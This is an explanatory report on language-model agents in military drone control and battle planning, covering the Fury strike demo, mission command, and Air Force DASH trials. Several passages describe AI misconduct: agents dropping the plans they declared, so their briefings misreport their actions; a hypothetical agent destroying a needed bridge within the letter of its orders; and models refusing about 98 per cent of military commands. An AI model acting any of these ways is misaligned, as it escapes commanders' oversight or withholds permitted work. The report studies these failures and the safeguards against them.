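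The commander decided what to look for and approved a strike before any drone had found the truck, much as an artillery officer using AFATDS can approve a class of attacks before the radar finds anything. Fury proposed how to search and which vehicles to use, and the commander accepted. Software alone identified the vehicle in view as the right one. In the lorry story, the commander saw a picture and a label before deciding. Someone watching the video feed might have been able to stop the drone, but only by noticing a mistake in a sequence whose last steps took seconds.

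The Pentagon's Swarm Forge experiment of 8 January shows how easily accounts of such tests can leave unclear whether a human or a drone chose the targets. In a short video described by Breaking Defense, a leader drone and three expendable drones hit three simulated tanks almost at once. The narrator says the leader "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Perhaps the operator chose the tanks and the leader drone only found them again, which would be a much smaller job than choosing them, but the narrator's phrase could describe either.

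A single successful strike is good evidence that the parts can work together on real vehicles, which was far from certain a few years ago, but it is weak evidence that the system is reliable. A system that fails half the time has an even chance of succeeding in any one run, and a company chooses which runs to publish. Scout AI itself estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before it could be deployed. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, thinks the United States has to pursue this kind of technology to stay competitive, but warns that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely. Collin Otis, Scout AI's technology chief, responds to such concerns by saying that the software is designed to work under defined rules of engagement, though those rules help only if the model correctly identifies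 what is in view.

### Lincoln Laboratory's flight-planning agents

Language-model agents have an easier job when a computer can check the answer. For a project called ASCEND, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly for the US military, built a team of three agents to plan drone flights. A manager agent ran the team and announced when the work was done, a researcher agent searched a collection of documents for relevant facts, and a planner agent produced the route. The laboratory had originally wanted a search-and-rescue tool that would follow regional flying rules.

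In one test, the developers asked for a continuous flight from Biggs Airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, along the river for seven miles and back. The agents found the most direct route that avoided no-fly zones and kept to the height limits, and drew it on a map. The project has since moved to a Federal Aviation Administration programme, and the Pentagon is sponsoring further work.

The order for this flight also left some choices open, such as the exact turning points, but most were easy to check. A no-fly zone has published borders, so ordinary software can test every point on a route against them before take-off. No published data could settle whether a covered lorry on a bridge is military. The agents' success at Biggs Airfield is therefore encouraging evidence that an orchestrator can plan routes, but little evidence that it can interpret words like "threat".

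Daniel Stabile, who worked on ASCEND, first tried a small model that was cheap and fast, but couldn't get it to plan missions at all. A larger, slower one worked. This could matter for systems like Scout AI's, which puts smaller models on the vehicles. While the link to the large model holds, the small ones only need to carry out their share of the plan. If the link fails and the plan no longer fits the situation, a small model on a drone may have to do the kind of planning that Stabile's small model couldn't do. The laboratory doesn't give the sizes of its models, and small models have been improving quickly, so the ones on the vehicles may be able to do this planning, but Stabile's result is a reason to test them in that situation.

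### How often the translation goes wrong

None of these projects has published how often the drones' instructions match what the speaker meant, which is the figure a commander would most want. The Pentagon is withholding the contest results until the contest ends, Scout AI's announcement includes no count of failed runs, and Lincoln Laboratory describes a successful route but gives no success rate.

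Defense One (2026) reports a paper, with a co-author named Saltsman, in which agents based on the best-known language models rejected military commands about 98 per cent of the time. Refusing this often would make those models nearly useless for the job, but an operator can see a refusal and give the order some other way. A misread command is harder to notice because the resulting plan looks normal. The 98 per cent figure may not apply to Fury, since Scout AI retrains commercial-style models for military planning.

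The same article quotes researchers who point out that "a waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction". Such a drone follows a list of points, so it can fly to the wrong place only if someone enters the wrong point or the equipment fails. An agent can also do so by misinterpreting the order, and the researchers argue that armed forces have no established way to detect or measure such failures.

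Small error rates add up over several steps. Suppose an agent has to identify the goal, fill in missing details, divide up the tasks, check the plan against the rules and write the final instructions, and gets each step right 98 per cent of the time. If errors at each step are independent, it gets the whole order right about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵). A unit that gave 50 orders a day would see about five go wrong. At 95 per cent per step, the success rate falls to 77 per cent, and about eleven would go wrong. The real rate could be higher because later steps can catch some errors, but those steps can also build on a mistake and make it harder to see.

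A useful test would give the same incomplete orders to agents and to experienced officers, then ask the people who wrote the orders which plans they would have accepted. It should also count how often the agent asked a question that mattered, asked needlessly or guessed. An overall success rate could be misleadingly high if most of the test orders were as precise as "echelon left".

### What three safeguards catch

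Designers can guard against bad translations in several ways, and the common ones catch quite different mistakes.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan back before launch | The wrong bridge, an unwanted end time or too narrow a definition of "military" | Changes after approval, and gaps that the officer also overlooks |
| Fixed geographic limits | A vehicle that leaves its area or enters closed airspace, whatever the reason | Any mistake inside the area, such as attacking the wrong blue truck |
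| Separate authority for weapons | An order to watch that turns into an attack | A wrong identification that the second person also accepts |

A read-back works only if it includes what the agent added. "Watching the bridge for military vehicles" repeats the officer's words and gives her nothing to correct. "Watching the north road bridge until cancelled, using three drones; covered lorries will not be reported" takes a few seconds to read and shows her four choices the agent made that she might want to change. The software should also produce the read-back from the finished instructions to the drones. If the model writes it from the original sentence, the read-back can match the order even when the instructions send the drones somewhere else.

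Fixed limits are the most dependable of the three, because ordinary code can compare a position with a boundary without understanding the order. The code has to run outside the language model, where the model can't change it. It also needs the drone's position, and the prize's designers expect the drones to operate where an enemy is jamming GPS. If the position estimate is wrong by several kilometres, the boundary gives no protection.

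Keeping weapons under separate authority limits the damage from most of the errors in the bridge example. If the agent can move cameras but can't release a weapon, a wrong guess loses time and information, and someone else has to look at the target before anyone attacks it. The separation also slows the system, and it fails when the drone can't reach that person. Designers must then choose between a drone that doesn't fire and one that relies on permission it received earlier, as in Scout AI's demonstration.

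Lost connections also undermine the read-back. An officer may approve a plan at 10:00, lose contact at 10:05 and still see that plan on her screen at 10:30, although the agent changed it at 10:10. To prevent this problem, the Defense Innovation Unit told companies that their software must show realistically what the drones are doing and whether anyone can reach them, "preventing false assumptions of control". During a blackout, the most accurate display would show each drone's last confirmed position, the time of that report and the changes the agent is allowed to make without her.

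## Commander's intent as an instruction to an agent

An officer who has lost contact with her drones depends on the agent to make the changes she would have made. Commanders have long had the same problem with human subordinates. The US Army addresses it with a doctrine called mission command, in which commanders explain the purpose of an operation and let subordinates work out how to achieve it. Some officers now want to direct agents the same way.

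### Mission command

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the doctrine to Prussia, which reformed its army after losing to Napoleon at Jena in 1806. The reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of that staff from 1857, believed that commanders should issue only essential orders and leave tactical details to subordinates. The German army wrote this method, known as *Auftragstaktik*, into its regulations in 1888. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Auftragstaktik*, *Auftrag* refers to a task's purpose and objective, and the whole word describes a way of leading people, not a tactic.

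The US manual bases mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, often with a few key tasks. It should let subordinates achieve what the commander wants without further orders, even if the plan fails. Commanders write it themselves, in no more than a brief paragraph, and deliver it in person where possible so that subordinates can ask questions. Mission orders tell subordinates what result to achieve but not how. Disciplined initiative is the duty to follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, and then to do what best serves the intent. Subordinates should consult the commander before departing from the plan if there is time. If they are unsure whether to ask or to seize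 a passing opportunity, the Army wants them to act within the intent.

In one of the manual's examples, high winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily in July 1943. Small groups that had landed far from their drop zones cut communications lines, set up roadblocks and attacked enemy positions without waiting to regroup. The defenders thought they were facing a much larger force.

Practice doesn't always match the manual. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, then head of its training command, admits that many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere".

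### The argument for commanding agents

Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues most directly for giving agents a commander's intent. An Air Force cyber officer, he runs dozens of agents on computers in his basement to search for underpriced AI hardware. He gives them a mission and an intent and lets them keep working when nobody can reach him. He wants the Pentagon to stop treating agents as tools and organise them into units under human commanders. The Belfer Center paper on war planning had already predicted that agents could instantly synchronise a commander's intent across a whole battlefield.

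The argument has three steps:

1. A statement of intent tells subordinates what matters when the plan fails.
2. Agents can read ordinary language and make new plans.
3. Commanders can therefore direct agents by giving them an intent.

Giving an agent the commander's intent is attractive because nobody can write a rule for every surprise. AFATDS keeps applying its old weights until an officer changes them, but an agent that understood the purpose of the battle could change its own plan.

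### Three plans for one river crossing

A statement of intent can tell an agent what matters only if the commander has put it into the statement. In an invented example, a battalion commander gives an agent some drones and the authority to propose orders for infantry and artillery. She writes:

> Hold the river crossing at the road bridge until noon on Friday, so that the enemy cannot reach our supply road on the west bank. Keep our casualties low. At noon on Friday we control the crossing, no enemy forces are on the west bank and the supply road is open.

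The agent could propose any of these plans.

| Plan | Why it fits the statement | The commander's view |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the infantry on the west bank, watch the far side with drones and shell enemy columns as they approach | The enemy can't reach the bridge, and the infantry stay under cover | She accepts it |
| Send a company across to block the two roads that lead to the bridge | The enemy can't get near the crossing | She accepts it, though it is riskier |
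| Destroy the middle of the bridge tonight and watch the gap with drones | The enemy can't cross, and hardly any soldiers are at risk | She rejects it, because the division will attack across the bridge on Saturday |

The commander assumed her own side would need the bridge after Friday but didn't write that down. Destroying the bridge may even be the best plan according to the statement alone, since it would probably cause the fewest casualties. Most officers would take "hold" to mean keeping the bridge usable. A language model trained on many accounts of battles over bridges might do the same, but the statement doesn't require it to.

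Following Army doctrine would have prevented this mistake, because it tells commanders to relate their purpose to the intent of the headquarters above them. Commanders often leave that out. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, describes a study by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues of 35 intent statements from US Army exercises. Only eight mentioned higher-level goals, perhaps partly because the exercises didn't simulate the headquarters above. The least common component was "anti-goals", or outcomes to avoid. Australian officers also rated anti-goals least important, and British officers who listed what an intent should contain included no equivalent. A mention of Saturday's attack or an instruction not to destroy the bridge would have ruled out the bad plan.

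Human subordinates can often manage without being told this because they already know much of it. Stewart cites two Canadian defence researchers, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, who compare intent to an iceberg. The written statement is the small part above the water, and below it are the personal, military and cultural expectations people use to interpret it. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a design for planning software, treats the higher commander's intent as something a program can extract from the text of an order, but Saturday's attack could not have been inferred from the text of this order.

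Adding goals to the statement can cause a different problem. The Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* recommends a single objective and the reason for it, because several priorities compete unless the commander ranks them. The bridge statement includes both holding the crossing and keeping casualties low, but not how many soldiers the commander would accept losing to hold it.

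### What a back-brief would reveal

In a back-brief, subordinates explain to the commander how they plan to carry out an order. The Army manual includes an early example from the American Civil War. In April 1864 General Grant told General Sherman to break up an opposing army and push deep into enemy territory. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. In his reply, Sherman added a promise to keep the enemy too busy to send troops against Grant, which showed that he understood how his campaign fitted into the larger one.

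A back-brief would expose the plan to destroy the bridge if the agent described it plainly. If the agent instead wrote "deny the crossing by fire", a tired commander might approve the plan without realizing that it meant destroying the bridge.

A back-brief, like the read-back of a drone order, can't cover changes the agent makes after approval. Suppose the commander approves the plan to shell approaching columns, then loses contact on Thursday night. If enemy vehicles get onto the bridge, the agent may direct the guns to bring it down. She would know this in advance only if she had asked what the agent would do in that case. Davidovic objects more generally that agents reshape an intent as they turn it into sub-goals.

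Agents may also abandon the plans they describe. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three openly available models on web, programming and simulated household tasks. Each agent wrote a plan and then carried out the task. The researchers counted a plan as kept if the agent completed all the checkable steps in the order it had given, even if it did other things in between. Agents kept between 12 and 68 per cent of their plans, depending on the model and the type of task. They kept long plans least often. On one set of web tasks, Qwen3.6 kept 59 per cent of plans with four or five steps but 5 per cent of those with more than ten.

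Disciplined initiative sometimes requires dropping a plan, but these agents often seem to have lost track of their plans rather than improved on them. When Oota and colleagues used software that held an agent to the type of plan it had chosen, the success rate on the household tasks rose from 48 to 92 per cent. None of the tasks was military, but the results are a good reason to compare an agent's actions with its back-brief while it works and to alert the commander when they diverge.

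### How closely models follow an intent

Language models can turn a commander's intent into a plan. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe an Army Research Laboratory program that drafts courses of action within seconds and revises them when the commander comments. They report that the program also improved alignment with commanders' intentions.

*Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) reports more detailed measurements from the board game Risk. It used 1,053 written strategies, each paired with its correct troop placement, from *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022), which represents a commander's intent as a set of goals and constraints. Six language models read the strategies and placed troops on a map of 21 territories. The researchers measured the least movement needed to turn each model's placement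 into the correct one, so a score of zero is a perfect match.

| How the model planned | Distance from the correct placement, across six models |
|---|---|
| It answered directly | 0.58 to 0.76 |
| It searched through many possible plans | 0.76 to 1.01 |
| It searched only plans that met limits drawn from the strategy | 0.51 to 0.59 |

In the last method, the model first turned the strategy into specific constraints. "Reinforce a border" might become "place five troops on Territory A", and the software would discard moves that broke this constraint. Every model's moves matched the intent more closely than when it answered directly, by 3 to 22 per cent. Searching without the constraints made all six models worse at matching the intent. An agent that considers more plans may therefore stray further from what the commander wanted, unless something checks each plan against the intent.

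The scores don't show how much the errors mattered. A placement that differed from the correct one may have served the strategy just as well or ruined it. Alrashedy and colleagues list vague instructions among the main causes of failure, because the model then derives an incomplete set of limits, as it would from the bridge statement.

They also asked 18 people to state an intent and play with three versions of the system. One followed the intent, another ignored it and tried only to win, and the third deliberately worked against it. Participants rated the first version higher for alignment and trust. This is encouraging, but it is easier to recognise a system that is working against you than to notice that a sensible-looking plan gives up a bridge you will need later.

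### What doctrine expects of a subordinate

The Army manual assumes that the person who receives a commander's intent has trained with that commander, has earned trust and knows the law. An agent can imitate some of these qualities, and written rules can substitute for some of the others.

A language model can imitate the part of shared training that comes from books, since it can learn from manuals and case histories. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, think a soldier could give an intent to a swarm of drones if soldier and machine had the same "contextual reference points". They want the Army to collect these as data. Written briefings can add more, like the documents that the Air Force gave AI tools in its DASH-3 trials of AI-generated attack plans. But mission command also depends on experience that nobody writes down. For example,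 a lieutenant who saw the commander lose her temper over a needlessly destroyed bridge knows to spare bridges where possible, even if the next order doesn't mention them.

A test record can replace some of the trust, but it must be more detailed than a human officer's. An officer who can plan an attack can almost certainly read a map, but an agent's abilities vary much more from task to task. Nichols notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander therefore needs test results from tasks very close to the mission.

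Written rules can cover the clearest parts of the law. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) simulates a military checkpoint with four gates. If someone orders every vehicle and drone to the east gate, the software looks up the three most relevant rules, finds one that requires each gate to keep at least one of them, and adds that rule to the model's instructions. A second check then compares the model's decision with the rules. The best of the four small models tested succeeded every time and took about four seconds to respond.

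This design has two weaknesses that would matter more in targeting. The software finds rules partly by matching their words to the order's, so an order to hold a crossing might not bring up a rule about hospitals. The checker and the planner are also the same model with different instructions, so both may misread the order in the same way. Designers could fix these problems by applying the most important rules to every order and using a different model as the checker. Written rules still can't settle questions of judgement, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

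A subordinate's ability to refuse is harder to replace. Stewart retells a story about a Prussian major who made a tactical error by following an order and explained that he had learned to treat a superior's order as if it came from the king. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because he would know when not to obey. Language models can refuse too, but some reject nearly every military command, whereas the prince expected an officer to judge which orders to disobey. Nichols removes refusals from the models he runs at home and then retests them. Engineers could do the same for the Pentagon and train models on the law of war, as he suggests. The agent would then refuse the kinds of orders its developers had taught it to refuse, which is useful but a weaker check than a subordinate who can object for reasons of their own.

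An agent has nothing like a fear of punishment. Nichols accepts that it has no career to lose and can't legally have a guilty mind. Under Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so they already answer for what their subordinates do. A human subordinate also answers to the commander, so both have a reason to be careful, but with an agent only the commander does.

Under mission command, commanders should decide how much freedom to give each subordinate by considering factors such as training, trust, shared understanding, and legal and ethical ambiguity. By those standards, the doctrine supports keeping a new agent under tight control in targeting. Nichols recommends starting with intelligence and cyber operations, in units where ten people, including a lawyer, supervise the agents. He would "hold the line before kinetic force", meaning physical attacks. But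 intelligence work includes deciding what to look for, where to look and what an object is, so his limit would keep agents away from the weapons but still let them make three of the five decisions in the lorry story.

### Human subordinates misread intent too

Defenders of the idea can reply that critics are comparing agents with an ideal officer. The best evidence for this is an experiment that Shattuck, a US Army lieutenant colonel, describes in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*. Four battalion commanders wrote orders for a defensive battle, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. The researchers then gave the company commanders two reports of unexpected developments. In one, a company could no longer complete its task but could still help the battalion achieve its goal. In the other,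 the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next.

The battalion commanders thought the company commanders' responses matched their intent in only 17 of 32 cases. Shattuck considered three of these matches coincidental, because the company commanders had misinterpreted the information. In three more, the decisions were quite different from what the battalion commander had wanted. That left 11 real matches, or 34 per cent, even though every company commander had given a back-brief. How long they had worked for their battalion commander, from a week to 21 months, made no clear difference.

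Stewart thinks the test was too strict. It measured whether company commanders chose the solution their superior had in mind, but an intent can allow several good solutions, as the bridge statement did. The true rate of acceptable decisions was probably higher than 34 per cent. Even so, the results weaken the case against agents, because shared experience seems to have helped these officers less than the doctrine suggests. With only 16 company commanders, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

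Agents might avoid some of the officers' mistakes. The company commanders who failed generally didn't refer to the statement of intent, but a program can give it to the model before every step. Developers can also rehearse an agent more thoroughly than any commander could rehearse a human subordinate. They can run it through hundreds of versions of the bridge battle overnight, count how often it destroys the bridge, log each new plan to see where it went wrong, and change the agent's instructions.

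These tests will find only the problems that the testers think to include, and an intent matters most when something unexpected happens. Copies of an agent can also all make the same mistake at once, as Nichols acknowledges. Suppose 50 patrol leaders each have an independent 10 per cent chance of misreading an order. On average five will misread it, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. If 50 copies of an agent always interpret the order identically, the average is still five, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 50 get it wrong. But once someone finds the mistake, a single correction can fix every copy.

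The Risk scores can't be compared with Shattuck's percentages, so it is unclear whether agents or officers follow an intent better. Agents and officers could both do Shattuck's exercise, in the same kind of side-by-side test that drone orders need, as long as the battalion commanders judged the responses without knowing which came from people.

Until there are results from such a test, a commander who gives an agent an intent should write more than the brief paragraph that doctrine recommends. For the bridge, she could add that the division needs it on Saturday, that the agent must not destroy it even if the enemy starts to cross, and that holding it is worth casualties up to a stated number. Each addition makes the order safer, but also more like the lists and limits that officers enter into AFATDS, which work only if someone has foreseen the problem.

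## Air Force trials of AI-generated attack plans

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has held experiments in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which military crews fight simulated battles with and without new software. Nobody has yet published a test of whether agents or officers follow a commander's intent better, but DASH is a rough equivalent for attack planning. Most of the published DASH results come from the Air Force's own announcements and officers.

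The crews are mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. Each round lasts about two weeks. Programmers watch the crews work, write tools for them and change the tools after each trial. The Air Force keeps the battles unclassified so that companies and allies can take part easily.

### A separate program for each decision

The experiments follow the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which Colonel Jonathan Zall developed for the Air Force. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that the model divides command and control into 52 decisions and sets out what information people need to make each one. Thirteen of the decisions belong to battle management. Each could have its own software, and its output feeds the next decision. The Air Force has reported testing software for three of the thirteen.

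| Decision function | What the software produces | When the Air Force tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive actionable entity | Actions to take towards something on the map, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it | April 2025, May 2026, July 2026 |
| Match effectors | A ranked list of weapons or units that could carry out each action | July 2025, May 2026 |
| Generate battle courses of action | A plan that adds the support each match needs, such as refuelling or jamming | September 2025, May 2026, July 2026 |

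The second and third functions split the choice of weapon, which was a single decision in the lorry story, into two. The scope of the first function is less clear. DefenseScoop describes it as determining whether an object should become a target, while the Air Force describes it as working out which actions are "possible, permissible, and desirable". Under either description, the software proposes whether to attack, which is close to the decision the Pentagon promises to leave to people.

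Dividing the work this way lets the Air Force test each program separately and replace a bad one without rebuilding the rest. Zall wants the software to do most of the calculation while people concentrate on moral decisions and creative solutions. The programs would run "behind the glass", mostly out of the operators' sight, and give them options that offset human biases. Operators would not see how several programs had narrowed down those options.

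### DASH-1 and the sevenfold speed-up

The first round tested software that proposes actions. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), written on behalf of the Air Force, describes the round's two phases. American and Canadian battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then fought similar battles with software that four companies and a military team had written during the event.

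The software cut the average time to reach a decision sevenfold. The programs responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews handled alone, and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team that ran the experiment, said the software made about as many errors as people did.

The sevenfold figure measures people and software working together, so it is more useful than the speed of the software alone. But the crews worked without the software first, so by the second phase they had practised on a similar battle, which may explain some of the improvement. The Air Force could have measured the effect of practice by giving half the crews the software first. It also didn't publish the decision times or error rates behind its comparisons, so the round is fair evidence that the tools helped but doesn't reliably show by how much.

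### Conflicting accounts of DASH-2

In July 2025 six companies and a military team wrote software to match weapons with targets, a version of the weapon-target assignment problem. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes the trials, part of which a reporter watched. In the wargame, aircraft crossed into enemy territory, attacked and left. The battle managers could also use Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber units.

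Captain Steven Mohan, a participant, said a match often involves more than putting a bomb on an aircraft and may require two aircraft with different weapons, a third to gather intelligence, and a data link. When an order arrived, the software ranked the options, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose one. Another participant said the process took about ten minutes without AI.

Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, was enthusiastic about the results. Days after the Air Force's announcement, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, gave reporters a more cautious account. The table compares the official figures in the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) with the general's remarks in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

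| | Official release | General Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Recommendations in less than ten seconds | About eight seconds for software, about 16 minutes for people |
| Quantity | 30 times as many options as people alone | Ten plans from software, three from people |
| Quality | Accuracy "on par with human performance" | Some plans were not completely viable, and the errors were subtle |

The speed figures are hard to reconcile. The software finished 120 times as fast as people by General Claude's numbers, and 400 times as fast per plan by Breaking Defense's calculation. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times as fast. Claude and Ohlund were probably measuring different things, and Claude's figure of eight seconds covers only generating the plans. If an officer then spent a minute checking each of the ten plans, the job would take just over ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes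 without the software.

The two accounts of quality are compatible because the official release compares the software's errors with people's, while the general was describing whether the plans would work. Hurried crews may have produced many unworkable plans too. The Air Force didn't publish the crews' error rate for this round, but it disclosed that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single fix would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. If a program produces 6,000 recommendations in an hour, 1,800 are bad when 70 per cent are valid, and 600 are bad when 90 per cent are valid. A crew with the same error rate would produce far fewer bad plans because it produces far fewer plans.

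The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives General Claude's example of a subtle error. The software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor, which detects heat, without allowing for cloudy weather. A reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing the sensor with the forecast, since the aircraft, range and timing could all be right. Claude blamed the two-week schedule and expected later versions to include such factors. For the foreseeable future, he wanted a person to check that the plans were viable.

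### DASH-3 and the 97 per cent result

The third round, in September 2025, moved on to complete courses of action. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain, six companies and a military software team took part. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that the problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating an odd electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

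People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which contained the commander's intent and spreadsheets of figures on missiles and jammers, including their chances of defeating particular targets. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

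Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense several reasons not to read too much into the comparison:

- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training. Most participants knew Air Force operations in the air, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare.
- Some participants were junior. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
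- The crews normally use classified networks with real performance data. Here they had to work with unclassified approximations.
- The company with the best tool had prepared the briefing carefully, putting all the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written parts for its software.

The organisers also put the crews under time pressure, and people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best software retained all of it. This is an advantage because a staff in a large war would also face unfamiliar problems with too little time. One battle manager at DASH-2 told DefenseScoop that he would naturally think of a reconnaissance plane when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Software with information on every service's equipment could help most with options outside an officer's training.

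Still, the headline figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best crew, or an average tool and an average crew. The Air Force didn't publish the other tools' scores or the number of plans used to calculate either percentage. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

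The 97 per cent figure also doesn't show whether the developers had fixed the kind of mistake General Claude described. Henley reports that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. That would test whether a program can reroute aircraft, but not necessarily whether it accounts for cloud blocking an infrared sensor.

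Ohlund said none of the companies' six tools was ready for planning staffs to use. Breaking Defense reports that generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can execute. If software did all 13 steps, with a 97 per cent chance of getting each one right and with independent errors, only about two-thirds of the plans would contain no mistakes (0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67).

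General Claude's solution of having a person check the plans is also weaker in this setting than it sounds. The crews' unfamiliarity with ships and jammers probably helps explain why only 48 per cent of their own plans passed, and it would also make it hard for them to spot the few bad plans from the software. The best reviewer is someone who knows the equipment, and a busy headquarters may have few of those people. The Air Force could plant known errors in the software's plans and count how many the crews catch, but it hasn't published such a test.

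### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force connected all three functions in a larger experiment called MASH (the M stands for "multi"). Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes how one program recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons or units for each action, and a third built plans around the ranked matches. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation used programs from different companies, and that an orchestrator built by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

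Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could complete five or six in that time with the software. This is one officer's estimate, and his team had also gained a week's practice. But the estimate covers the whole job, and it is much closer to DASH-1's sevenfold improvement than to the 400-fold figure from DASH-2. Once software produces plans in seconds, people account for most of the remaining time, so a staff can go much faster only by cutting the time people spend on each plan.

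MASH also created a new way for mistakes to spread. The third program starts from the second program's matches, so if the second doesn't account for the weather, the third may add a tanker and an escort to a mission whose weapon can't detect the target. The extra detail makes the plan look better prepared. Each company might also assume that another company's program handles the weather. Crews used the same screen for every company's software, which made the tools easier to learn but could make errors harder to trace.

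Ohlund said analysis of the results was continuing, and the Air Force's account gives no accuracy figures. He said the aim was to present "the highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander". Battle managers can't order a space or cyber operation themselves, so they would prepare the options for a general who can, and the general would choose from a menu that three programs had already narrowed.

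Another DASH round followed in July 2026. Teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that a Space Force officer led the crew and that the rules of engagement changed during the battles. Changing the rules was a useful addition, because a change can make a plan unlawful to carry out a minute after the software wrote it. The announcement, which Edwards (2026) dates to 8 September in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, contains no figures for speed or accuracy.

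Ohlund wants future rounds to include more ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic but harder to score. Evaluators can check whether a missile has the range to reach a ship, but experienced officers may disagree about whether sinking it is worth losing two aircraft.

### Which tools use language models

The Air Force has not confirmed whether any particular DASH tool uses a language model. Its announcements don't name the companies and mostly refer to "AI", "machines" or "algorithms". By contrast, COA-GPT's and Thunderforge's developers have said that those planning tools use language models.

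Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the DASH-1 tools as "agentic AI" that acts without waiting for a prompt. This term doesn't prove that the tools used a language model, because programmers called other kinds of software "agents" long before language models existed. The article also calls the Transformational Model an AI, although Zall and DefenseScoop describe it as a way of breaking down decisions.

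At least some of the tools probably used language models. The strongest hint comes from DASH-3, where Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) but remained alert to the risk, especially with language models that lack training in military jargon. The DASH-2 programs that produced thousands of options may have worked more like the older matching software, by searching through combinations of weapons and targets. Their speed fits that explanation, but many copies of a language model running at once could also be fast.

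A search program will ignore cloud in every plan if its programmers left cloud out. A language model may, without being instructed to, account for cloud blocking infrared sensors in one plan but fail to do so in the next. A few well-chosen tests could expose the search program's fault, but finding the language model's might take hundreds of repeated runs.

### How long it would take to read the plans

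Two of the companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If a person needed 30 seconds to read each solution, reading 6,000 would take 50 hours, so it would take about 50 people reading without a break to keep up with one company's software.

Thirty seconds is enough to read a short plan but probably not to check its fuel, weather, sensors and timing. The table shows how long one person would need to review the solutions to the 20 problems, at 30 seconds and at five minutes per solution.

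| What the person reviews | Solutions | At 30 seconds each | At five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from one company | 6,000 | 50 hours | 500 hours |
| The top ten for each problem | 200 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| The top three for each problem | 60 | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| The top one for each problem | 20 | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |

One person keeping up with an hour of problems could skim the top three solutions to each, but couldn't properly check even the top one. Five people could properly check the top three. Either way, software or a ranking rule has to discard about 99 per cent of the solutions before a person sees any.

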